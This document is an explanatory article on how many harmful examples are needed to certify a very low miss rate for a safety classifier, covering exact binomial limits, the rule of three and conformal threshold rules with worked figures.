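# How Many Harmful Examples It Takes to Certify a Very Low Miss Rate

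## What a miss-rate certificate claims

A safety classifier is a program that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Companies use these classifiers to block requests that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should not answer. Engineers build similar programs for cars, robots and aircraft, where the inputs are sensor readings or predicted movements and the harm is a crash. Most of these programs give each input a score, which is higher the more likely the input is to be harmful. They flag every input that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks and let the others pass.

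A classifier's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the probability that a new harmful input scores below the classifier's threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless input. A miss-rate certificate is a statistical claim, based on labelled examples, that the miss rate at a particular threshold is no higher than a target, usually written α. For dangerous material, α may be as low as 0.0001, or one miss in ten thousand harmful inputs.

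Any miss-rate target is easy to meet if false alarms do not matter. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver warning system that always sounds the alarm. It never misses a dangerous situation, but it is useless because its false-alarm rate is 100%. Lowering any classifier's threshold moves it towards that extreme, and how many false alarms each step adds depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap. Real classifiers fall between complete overlap, where no threshold separates the two groups, and no overlap, where some threshold makes no errors of either kind. More calibration data cannot reduce the overlap.

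A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting thresholds for text classifiers, gives the example of an email filter with a 1% false-alarm rate that sends 500 legitimate messages to human analysts every day. That filter misses one in ten of the messages it should catch. Reducing its miss rate to one in ten thousand would require a much lower threshold and, unless the scores separate legitimate messages from the rest very well, would give the analysts far more messages to review.

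### Why the targets are so small

The miss rate is the fraction of harmful attempts that a classifier misses, so the number of misses grows with the number of attempts. If a service receives a million harmful requests, a classifier with a miss rate of 1% lets about 10,000 through, and one with a miss rate of 0.01% still lets about 100 through. Whether 100 misses are tolerable depends on the harm, because a hundred insults that get past a comment filter matter less than a hundred usable answers about nerve agents.

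Luo and colleagues work with far looser targets, such as 5%. That is defensible for a collision warning system, because most drivers will face at most one collision and so rely on the system perhaps once. By contrast, the operator of a popular online service uses a single classifier with a single threshold to screen every attempt.

### Only harmful examples carry information about misses

The miss rate is the proportion of harmful inputs that a classifier fails to flag, so harmless inputs do not affect it. Suppose that a team labels a million inputs from its traffic and finds that 200 of them are harmful. Its sample size for the miss rate is 200. The other 999,800 labels help estimate the false-alarm rate very precisely but add nothing about misses. Overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be right on 99.98% of the million inputs while missing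 every harmful one.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that when a guarantee has to hold within one class, the sample size that counts is the number of examples of that class. (Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn the ranks of held-out scores into guarantees about new cases.) The driver-warning method follows this rule, since its first step is to keep only the scores of unsafe situations. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) defines its target the same way, as the fraction of unsafe flight paths for which the pilot was not alerted early enough.

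The reverse approach, setting the threshold from harmless examples alone, controls only false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a limit on the false-alarm rate for such a threshold, but states that the result does not bound the miss rate. The proof uses only the scores of safe inputs, so it would hold even if every harmful input scored below the threshold.

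Harmless examples cannot replace harmful ones in the certificate, even though they are usually easier to collect. They are still useful for training, because a classifier that separates the two groups better can run at a low threshold with fewer false alarms.

### Calibration examples and what they must have in common with new cases

The harmful examples used to set or test the threshold form the calibration set, which must be separate from the training data. Training fits a classifier to its examples, so harmful training examples tend to score higher than new harmful inputs, and a miss rate measured on them comes out too low. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore ask for examples that were not used in training.

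The calibration examples must also resemble future inputs. The stronger version of this requirement is that the calibration examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. The weaker version is that they are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are always exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable too, but they aren't independent, because each draw changes which names are left.

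Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example of variables that are exchangeable but not independent. Two variables each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. The variables are not independent because, when the first is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0. They are exchangeable because swapping them leaves every probability unchanged.

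The weaker condition matters in practice. In the driving example, the calibration snippets come from many different scenes, while the snippets a car meets on one trip all come from the same scene and are therefore related to one another. Each new snippet, taken on its own, is still exchangeable with the calibration snippets, so a guarantee that needs only exchangeability covers it.

Methods that rest on these conditions alone are called distribution-free. Their guarantees hold for any distribution of scores, any size of calibration set, and any classifier, though a poor classifier will raise more false alarms. A certificate still covers only inputs like those used for calibration. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a filter that scores prompts before a language model answers them. Prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, scored much higher on average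 than the unsafe prompts in a second set, XSTest. A threshold that looks highly effective on AdvBench may therefore protect less well against other harmful requests.

### The average guarantee and the high-confidence guarantee

A "guaranteed miss rate" can mean two different things. To see how they differ, suppose a team sorts ten harmful calibration examples by score and considers a threshold of 0.62, the third-lowest score.

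| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Result at 0.62 | missed | missed | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |

Suppose an eleventh harmful input arrives. If it is exchangeable with the ten, and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to fall in any of eleven places: below 0.31, in one of the nine gaps between neighbouring scores, or above 0.98. Three of those places are below 0.62, so the chance of a miss is 3 in 11, or about 27%. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.31, the lowest score, only one place is below it, and the chance of a miss falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

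This is the average guarantee, which textbooks also call marginal. It covers the whole procedure of drawing a calibration set, setting the threshold and testing a new case. If many teams each drew their own ten harmful examples, set the threshold at the lowest score and then tested one new harmful input, about one team in eleven would miss theirs.

But each of those teams would have a different threshold, with its own true miss rate. Teams whose ten examples happened to include a very low-scoring one would have lower thresholds and miss fewer harmful inputs than the others. If the examples are independent, nearly four teams in ten would have a true miss rate above the 9% average, and about one in eighteen would miss more than a quarter of all harmful inputs.

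The high-confidence guarantee accounts for this variation by setting an accepted risk, δ (delta), that the draw of the calibration set leads to a false certificate. With δ at 5%, at least 95% of teams using the method must get a threshold whose true miss rate meets the target. For ten examples and a threshold at the lowest score, the smallest target that satisfies this condition is about 26%. The same threshold and data also satisfy the average guarantee with a target of about 9%.

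Which guarantee an operator needs depends on how the threshold will be used. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the normal case, in which the practitioner draws one calibration sample, computes one threshold and uses it for all later predictions. A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets is then of limited use. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee because an unlucky draw can leave the error rate well above the nominal one. It argues for a guarantee tied to the calibration set actually used.

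The gap between the two narrows as the calibration set grows. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, for a target error of 10%, 1,000 calibration examples typically give a true error between 8% and 12%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also finds, in a demonstration on synthetic data, that the average is a fair guide with 1,000 examples but a poor one when the calibration set is small.

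Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee because it needs fewer examples and weaker assumptions. They need only thirty dangerous situations to tune a warning system to an average miss rate of 5%. Catching all thirty would not show with high confidence that a fixed system's miss rate is below 5%, because a system that misses exactly 5% would catch all thirty more than one time in five. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the high-confidence guarantee also requires independent examples, because if the examples are only exchangeable, the calibration scores need not settle near the true distribution as their number grows.

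Luo and colleagues also argue that the average guarantee always holds, while the high-confidence guarantee fails with probability δ. This is true, but it is less of an advantage than it seems, because the average already includes the unlucky calibration sets. Luo and colleagues concede that their guarantee may reassure a single driver more than a company with a large fleet, for which several failures could happen together. A service that applies one threshold to a million harmful attempts is in the company's position, because an unlucky calibration set makes the miss rate too high for all million attempts.

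### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask for a low miss rate may be asking whether a given threshold is good enough, which threshold to choose, or how many harmful examples to collect. The same data are often used to answer more than one of these questions, and mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another leads to errors.

To test whether a threshold is good enough, a team sets it first and then counts the misses among harmful examples that weren't used to set it. If the team instead uses the harmful scores to choose the threshold, the miss rate on those examples underestimates the miss rate on new ones. In the ten-example table, the threshold of 0.62 misses two of the ten examples, or 20%, but the chance of missing the next harmful input is 27%.

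Luo and colleagues describe a common practice of adjusting the threshold until the observed miss rate is low and stopping there, which gives no guarantee. For example, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that guard language models, takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and benign statements, and sets one of its thresholds at the lowest harmful score. The paper calls the result a zero-miss guarantee on the observed dataset. This is true, but it would be true of any classifier, because no example scores below the lowest one. By the same reasoning as in the table, and provided that none of the hundred harmful records were used in training, the next harmful record from the same source has about a 1% chance of falling below that threshold, roughly a hundred times a target miss rate of 0.0001.

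One remedy is to use separate data for the two tasks. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a procedure called Calibrate-and-Audit, which uses one set of examples to fix the rule and a second, independent set to measure how it behaves. The harmful examples, already scarce, must then be split between the two sets. The alternative is to choose the threshold by a method whose guarantee already allows for that choice, which makes the second set unnecessary.

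The number of examples to collect has to be planned before labelling starts. It depends on the type of guarantee and grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the target miss rate. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, but their worked figures are for an error rate of 10%, so this advice can mislead at much lower targets. At a target of 0.0001, a classifier that exactly meets the target would miss an average of 0.1 examples in 1,000. A classifier with five times that miss rate would still miss none of the 1,000 about 60% of the time.

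## Testing a threshold that is already fixed

The most direct way to get a high-confidence guarantee is to fix the classifier's threshold permanently and then test it on new harmful examples. The test has four steps.

1. The team fixes the classifier, the threshold, the target α, the accepted risk δ and the number of examples n.
2. It runs n fresh harmful examples, unused in training or in choosing the threshold, through the classifier.
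3. It counts the misses, k.
4. It works out the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from n, k and δ, and certifies the threshold if the limit is α or lower.

Once the threshold is fixed, every example has the same chance, p, of scoring below it and being missed, where p is the true miss rate. If the n examples are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, whatever the scores look like and however the classifier works. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that this distribution is often an accurate description of the data, whereas most statistical models are only approximations. It would not be accurate for a set full of reworded copies of the same request, because those examples are not independent.

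### Deriving the upper limit

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of k or fewer misses among n examples is

P(k or fewer misses) = sum over j = 0, 1, …, k of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n examples are missed, and each term is the probability of exactly j misses. The sum falls as p rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to miss so few.

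Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method reverses this calculation. The team knows k and wants to find the values of p that would make so low a count improbable. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer misses is exactly δ.

Suppose a classifier misses 2 of 300 harmful examples, an observed rate of 0.67%, and the team accepts a 5% risk of wrongly certifying it. If the true miss rate were 1%, two or fewer misses would occur 42% of the time, so the data give little reason to rule out 1%. The probability is 6.0% at a true miss rate of 2%, 4.8% at 2.1%, and 0.6% at 3%. It equals 5% at about 2.08%, which is the upper limit on the true miss rate. The team can therefore certify a target of 2.1% but not one of 2%, even though the observed rate is about a third of either.

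The limit depends on the sample, but it falls below the true miss rate with probability less than δ. Let p be the true miss rate, and let c be the largest count of misses whose limit is below p. Higher counts have higher limits, so the limit is too low only if the team sees c or fewer misses. If the true rate were equal to the limit for c, the probability of seeing c or fewer misses would be δ, by construction. Because p is higher than that limit, the probability is below δ. This holds for every value of p. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), a course handout, proves the two-sided version in the same way.

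Most statistical software can compute the limit without summing binomial terms, because it equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this form to check how often a cheap model does unacceptably worse than an expensive one. In its example, no failures in 300 cases gives a limit of 0.76% at 90% confidence.

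The 5% risk is the chance that a classifier whose miss rate exceeds the target passes the test anyway. This differs from the chance that a certified classifier's miss rate is too high. If a company tested only classifiers that exceeded the target, at most about one in twenty would be certified, but every certificate would be false.

### When the classifier misses nothing

With no misses the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, which is the probability that all n examples score at or above the threshold. To certify a target α, that probability must be no more than δ when the miss rate equals α:

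(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. For a target α of 0.0001 and a risk δ of 5%, ln δ is −2.9957 and ln(1 − α) is −0.000100005. The quotient is 29,955.8, so the team needs 29,956 harmful examples, and the classifier must catch all of them.

| Target miss rate α | Examples needed with no misses, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) | Examples needed with no misses, 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) |
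|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same 95% figures for a related problem, counting harmful answers from a language model. The arithmetic does not depend on which event the team counts.

Each row needs ten times as many examples as the row above. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra examples, because n grows in direct proportion to 1/α but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the accepted risk from 5% to 1% adds 54% to the number of examples, and cutting it further to 0.1% brings the total to about 69,000 for a target of 0.0001. A team with 30,000 examples could certify a miss rate of 0.0001 with 95% confidence or 0.00023 with 99.9% confidence, but it could not certify 0.00001 at any reasonable δ.

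The formula can also be rearranged to give an upper limit on the miss rate after n examples with no misses, which is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is about 0.3% for 1,000 examples. For 520 examples, Kaur calculates 0.57%, or roughly one in 174.

### The rule of three

When the target miss rate α is small, the number of examples needed is about 3/α, because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − α) is very nearly −α. Likewise, the upper limit after n examples with no misses is about 3/n. For a target of 0.0001, the approximation gives 30,000 examples, 44 more than the exact answer.

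Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) introduced the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about the safety of a technique. Similarly, a few dozen test prompts without a miss provide hardly any evidence that a harmful-content filter has a very low miss rate.

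Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 observations, though it is already close at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

The rule of three limits a rate, but people sometimes mistake it for a limit on a count. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise its use to claim that three is a reasonable maximum for the number of events in future trials. If a classifier catches all of 30,000 harmful examples and its true miss rate is at the limit, 0.0001, the next 30,000 harmful inputs would produce three misses on average, and four or more about 35% of the time.

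### When the classifier misses one or more

A miss does not rule out a certificate, but it raises the number of examples the test needs. With one miss allowed, the probability of passing has two terms, for no misses and for exactly one:

(1 − α)^n + n × α × (1 − α)^(n − 1) ≤ δ

When n is large and α is small, the probability that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly α passes the test depends almost entirely on nα, its expected number of misses. At 95% confidence, nα has to reach 3.00 if the test allows no misses, 4.74 if it allows one and 6.30 if it allows two. Dividing these values by α gives approximately the number of examples needed.

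| Misses among the n examples | Examples needed for α = 0.0001, 95% confidence | Examples needed for α = 0.0001, 99% confidence | Observed miss rate at the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 0 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | about 66,400 | 0.000021 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | about 84,100 | 0.000032 |
| 3 | about 77,500 | about 100,500 | 0.000039 |
| 10 | about 169,600 | about 201,400 | 0.000059 |

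The last column shows how far below the target a classifier's observed miss rate must be. With one miss, the observed rate must be about a fifth of the target. With ten misses, it can be nearly three fifths, because a larger count gives a more precise estimate of the true rate.

A team that planned for 29,956 examples and found one miss has failed the test, because its upper limit is about 0.00016. The risk of a false certificate rises if the team then uses the table to justify labeling another 17,500 examples and certifies the threshold if the classifier catches all of them. A classifier whose miss rate is just above 0.0001 has a 5% chance of passing the first round. It also has a 15% chance of missing exactly one example in that round and, if it does, a 17% chance of missing none in the second. The total risk of a false certificate is about 7.6%, and a third round after a second miss would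 raise it again.

Before seeing any results, the team therefore has to choose n and the number of misses it will allow. Allowing a few misses requires more examples, but it is often worthwhile, because a classifier with half the permitted miss rate would fail the zero-miss test more than three-quarters of the time.

### Why approximate limits fail for rare events

Most people learn a simpler confidence interval in their first statistics course. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is r + 1.645 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and the square root is the estimated standard error. MIT calls this the plug-in interval and points out its worst fault: when the observed rate is zero, the standard error and the upper limit are zero too. A classifier tested on a single harmful example would be certified as having a miss rate of zero if it caught that example. *Safety evaluation and confidence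 intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, also warns that the common approximate methods cannot be used when a study records no adverse events.

The plug-in limit is still misleading after a miss. With one miss in 30,000 examples, it is 0.000088, which meets a target of 0.0001, while the exact limit is 0.000158, which does not. A team using the plug-in limit with 30,000 examples would accept a classifier with zero or one miss. A classifier with a miss rate just over 0.0001 would pass that test about 20% of the time, four times the risk the team thought it had accepted.

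Better approximations come closer to the intended 5% risk but still exceed it. The Wilson interval, which MIT prefers to the plug-in interval, calculates the standard error at the limit instead of at the observed rate. After no misses, its one-sided 95% limit is about 2.7/n, so it would certify a target of 0.0001 after about 27,050 clean examples, at a true risk of 6.7%. Tuyl and colleagues found that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the only popular frequentist method that leads to the rule of three.

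Other methods err in the opposite direction. Machine-learning papers often use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any n independent numbers between 0 and 1. It states that the observed average falls short of the true one by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). To use it here, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If a classifier has a true miss rate of α and misses nothing, the observed average falls short by α. Setting exp(−2nα²) ≤ δ gives

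n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

For a target miss rate of 0.0001 and a risk of 5%, this requires about 150 million harmful examples, while the exact test needs about 30,000. The certificate would be valid, but collecting that many examples would be impractical.

| Target miss rate α | Exact test, no misses, 95% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality, no misses, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 150 |
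| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 150 million |

The gap grows as the target shrinks because the exact requirement is proportional to 1/α and Hoeffding's is proportional to 1/α². Hoeffding's inequality has to hold in every case, including a fair coin, whose results vary as much as any yes-or-no outcome can. It takes an enormous number of tosses to tell a 50% coin from a 50.01% coin, but far fewer examples to tell a miss rate of zero from one of 0.01%, because the results hardly vary when a classifier rarely misses, and even one miss is informative.

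The extra examples are needed only because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. The sharper Chernoff bound, which uses the binomial distribution more fully, replaces 2α² with −ln(1 − α) when there are no misses, and this gives the exact formula. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when the quantity to average is not a yes-or-no outcome, for example when a team grades each miss by severity on a scale from 0 to 1 and so has no binomial count. For an ordinary count of misses, there is no reason to prefer it to the exact test.

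### Where the exact limit is conservative

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit exact because its chance of error never exceeds δ. That chance is often lower than δ because the number of misses must be a whole number. MIT explains that n examples can produce only n + 1 different counts, and so only n + 1 different limits. The chance of error jumps as the true rate passes each limit, so no interval of this kind can keep it at exactly 5% for every true rate.

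For a target miss rate of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, a test with between 29,956 and about 47,400 examples allows no misses. Within that range, a classifier with a miss rate just over the target becomes less likely to pass as the test grows. Its chance of passing is 5% with 29,956 examples, 1.8% with 40,000 and 0.9% with 47,000. At about 47,400 examples the test allows one miss, and the chance jumps back to almost 5%.

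*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* describes a trade-off between exact and approximate methods. Exact methods always provide at least the stated confidence, which is why some regulators insist on them, but they can require more examples. This drawback is mostly avoidable in a miss-rate test. A team that is free to choose n can pick one of the numbers at which another miss becomes acceptable. A team that already has 45,000 examples with no misses can claim a tighter upper limit on the miss rate, about 0.000067, if it has promised to report a limit and not just a pass or fail.

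The zero-miss sample sizes cannot be reduced without raising the risk of a false certificate. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 0.0001 catches all 29,956 examples with probability (0.9999)^29,956, which is 5% to three decimal places. The mid-P method, a popular correction for overly conservative tests, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It would certify 0.0001 after 23,025 examples with no misses, about 7,000 fewer, but a classifier at the target would catch all of them 10% of the time, which is double the risk.

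### One-sided and two-sided limits

Many calculators and papers report a two-sided 95% interval, with both a lower and an upper end. The usual version allows a 2.5% risk that the true rate is above the interval and a 2.5% risk that it is below. When there are no misses, the upper end solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

A miss-rate certificate needs only a one-sided upper limit, because it doesn't matter if the classifier misses less than the certificate allows. At 95% confidence, the right shortcut for that limit is 3/n. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is in effect a one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence. A team that used it to certify a miss rate of 0.0001 would need 36,887 examples with no misses, about 23% more than the one-sided test requires.

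Choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided limit after seeing the result can reduce the interval's coverage below its stated level. In 2004 StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, began switching to the one-sided limit whenever the count was zero, because the lower end of the interval is then zero and reserving a 2.5% risk of error for true rates below zero seemed wasteful. This lowered its upper limit for the expected number of events from 3.689 to 2.996. John Pezzullo, who wrote the calculator, reversed the change in 2007 after the economist Karl Schlag persuaded him that it was invalid, because the interval no longer had 95% coverage for some true rates. In a worked example from MIT with 20 trials and a two-sided 99% interval, switching after a count of zero lowers the upper end from 0.233 to 0.206, and coverage drops to about 98.7% for some true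 rates.

The coverage drops because a two-sided interval can be wrong at either end. When the true rate is just above the shortened upper limit, counts of zero already use up all of the allowed error, and unusually high counts add to it by pushing the lower limit above the true rate. A one-sided certificate sets no lower limit, so it cannot be wrong in that way, and a team that declared a one-sided test in advance can use 3/n without losing coverage.

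## Setting the threshold from the harmful examples

If a fixed threshold fails the test, the team learns that it is too high to certify, but not which lower threshold would pass. A rule from conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from the harmful calibration scores, and its guarantee accounts for choosing it from those scores. The rule has one version for the average guarantee and another for the high-confidence guarantee, which differ only in which of the sorted scores becomes the threshold.

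### The conformal rule

For the average guarantee, the procedure has three steps.

1. Score the n harmful examples with the finished classifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate j = floor(α(n + 1)), where floor means rounding down to a whole number.
3. Put the threshold at the j-th smallest score. If j is 0, flag every input.

In the ten-example table, a target of 20% gives 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, so j is 2 and the threshold is 0.48, the second-lowest score. A target of 5% gives 0.55, so j is 0. Ten examples are too few for a 5% target, so the rule falls back on a useless classifier that always raises the alarm.

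Statisticians call the chosen score the conformal quantile. Textbooks usually define it using the opposite order, because their scores are high when an example looks unusual. Angelopoulos and colleagues sort such scores in increasing order and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Reversing the order makes this the j-th smallest harmful score.

Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2018; conference version 2012) describes the same rule with p-values. The p-value of a new input is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of harmful calibration scores no higher than the input's score. The input passes without a flag only if its p-value is α or less, meaning that its score would be unusually low for a harmful input. Vovk proves that when the count includes only examples with one label, the guarantee holds for new cases with that label, so a miss-rate guarantee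 can ignore the harmless examples.

### Why the average guarantee holds

The reasoning used for the ten-example table works for any n and j. Suppose that no two scores are equal. The classifier misses a new harmful input if its score is below the j-th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the j lowest places in the combined list of n + 1 scores. Exchangeability makes every place equally likely. Therefore

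P(miss) = j / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality follows from step 2, since rounding down makes j no larger than α(n + 1).

Ties between scores can only lower this probability. The classifier flags inputs that score exactly at the threshold, so when it misses an input, at most j scores in the combined list, including the input's own, are at or below that input's score. At most j members of any list can meet that condition.

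### The levels a calibration set can reach

Because j is a whole number, n examples can produce only the average miss rates 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), 3/(n + 1) and so on. A target below 1/(n + 1) therefore cannot be met. For a target of 0.0001, n + 1 must be at least 10,000, so the average guarantee needs at least 9,999 harmful examples.

Above the minimum, the average miss rate gradually falls below the target as n grows, then jumps back up. The table shows this for a target of 1%.

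| Harmful examples n | α(n + 1) | j | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 (flags everything) |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00% |
| 198 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 199 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00% |
| 298 | 2.99 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 299 | 3.00 | 3 | 1.00% |

The 199th example moves the threshold from the lowest score to the second-lowest and doubles the average miss rate, from 0.5% to 1%. Between 99 and 198 examples, adding more tends to make the classifier worse for its users. The lowest score usually falls, which lowers the threshold and raises false alarms, though the target hasn't changed. For a target of 0.0001, the rule uses the lowest score for every n from 9,999 to 19,998. With 19,998 examples, the average miss rate is about 0.00005, and one more example moves the threshold to the second-lowest score.

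When no two scores are equal, the average miss rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the target, as Angelopoulos and Bates note. With 1,000 examples and a target of 10%, that gap is at most 0.1 percentage points. With 9,999 examples and a target of 0.0001, the gap can be as large as the target, so the lower bound on the average miss rate is zero, which is uninformative.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters for the same reason. Without it, a team might use the highest threshold whose observed miss rate is no more than α. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.0001, that threshold is the second-lowest score, which misses one example. The average miss rate on new inputs is then 2/10,001, about twice the target. With 1,000 examples, the observed miss rate has to be zero, so the threshold is the lowest score and the average miss rate is about ten times the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal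 Predictors with Small Datasets* shows that omitting the correction can raise the average error rate above its target by as much as 1/(n + 1). An increase of that size hardly matters at a 10% target, but at a target of 0.0001 it can make the miss rate several times the target.

### When some misses are worse than others

A team may want to limit the average harm from misses, giving a serious miss more weight than a mild one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to this case. Each example has a loss, which is at most B and never rises when the threshold falls. For a severity scale from 0 to 1, B is 1. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

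(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is a worst-case value for the loss on the new input, which is not yet known. If the team knew that loss, it could pick the highest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. That choice would treat the new input like the others, so by exchangeability its expected loss would be at most α. The real threshold is equal or lower, because B is at least as large as the true loss. Lowering the threshold never increases a loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

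Even if every calibration loss is zero, the condition requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, or n ≥ B/α − 1. With B equal to 1 and a target of 0.0001, the minimum is again 9,999 examples. Grading the misses therefore doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, but it gives the team more freedom above the minimum. With 19,999 examples, the losses can total at most 1, so the threshold could allow one miss of severity 1 or ten misses of severity 0.1. When every miss counts as 1, the method is identical to the conformal rule.

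The paper's experiments come close to their targets, but those targets are much looser. In one, the system had to identify the types of object in a photograph, with a 10% limit on the share it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 4,000 calibration images, it missed 9.96% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. In a test on images of gut polyps with 1,000 calibration images, the average was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 points.

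### How far a single threshold can stray

The standard deviations show that individual thresholds vary around the average. The exact distribution of this variation is known for misses if the calibration examples are independent and no two scores are equal.

Replace each harmful score with the fraction of all harmful inputs that score below it. Whatever classifier produced the scores, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold's true miss rate is the fraction for that threshold, so the miss rate at the j-th smallest score is the j-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

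true miss rate ~ Beta(j, n + 1 − j)

The average true miss rate is j/(n + 1), which matches the rank argument. When the threshold is the lowest score, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds any value x is (1 − x)^n, the probability that no calibration example falls in the lowest fraction x of the distribution.

For 9,999 examples and a target of 0.0001, this gives 0.9999^9,999, or 37%, so more than one team in three would deploy a threshold with a true miss rate above the target. One in twenty would have a true miss rate above 0.0003, and one in twenty would have a rate below 0.000005. The average across teams is exactly 0.0001.

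Collecting more examples reduces the size of the excess but not its frequency.

| Harmful examples n | j | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.0001 | Miss rate exceeded by one threshold in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1 | 37% | 0.00030 |
| 19,999 | 2 | 41% | 0.00024 |
| 99,999 | 10 | 46% | 0.00016 |
| 199,999 | 20 | 47% | 0.00014 |
| 999,999 | 100 | 49% | 0.00012 |

The chance of exceeding the target rises towards one half as j grows because the distribution becomes more symmetrical around its average. When j is 1, a few very bad thresholds pull the average up, so most thresholds are better than average. When j is 100, only about half are. A team that wants to be confident of meeting the target has to aim below it.

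### Meeting the target with high confidence

The high-confidence version of the rule does this by choosing a lower-ranked score. It uses the largest j for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j − 1) ≤ δ

The left side is the probability of at most j − 1 successes in n independent trials, each with success probability α. To see why, let q be the unknown but fixed score that exactly a fraction α of harmful inputs fall below. A threshold is too high only if it is above q. The j-th smallest calibration score is above q only if at most j − 1 of the n scores fall below q, and each score does so independently with probability α. The risk of a false certificate is therefore this binomial probability.

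Vovk proves that this condition is exact when the scores are continuous, so no larger j would be safe. He also gives simpler formulas that need more data. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is as wasteful here as it is for a fixed threshold. Another requires about 94,000 examples for a target of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, roughly three times as many as the exact condition. A computer can evaluate the binomial sum immediately, so a team has no reason to use the simpler formulas.

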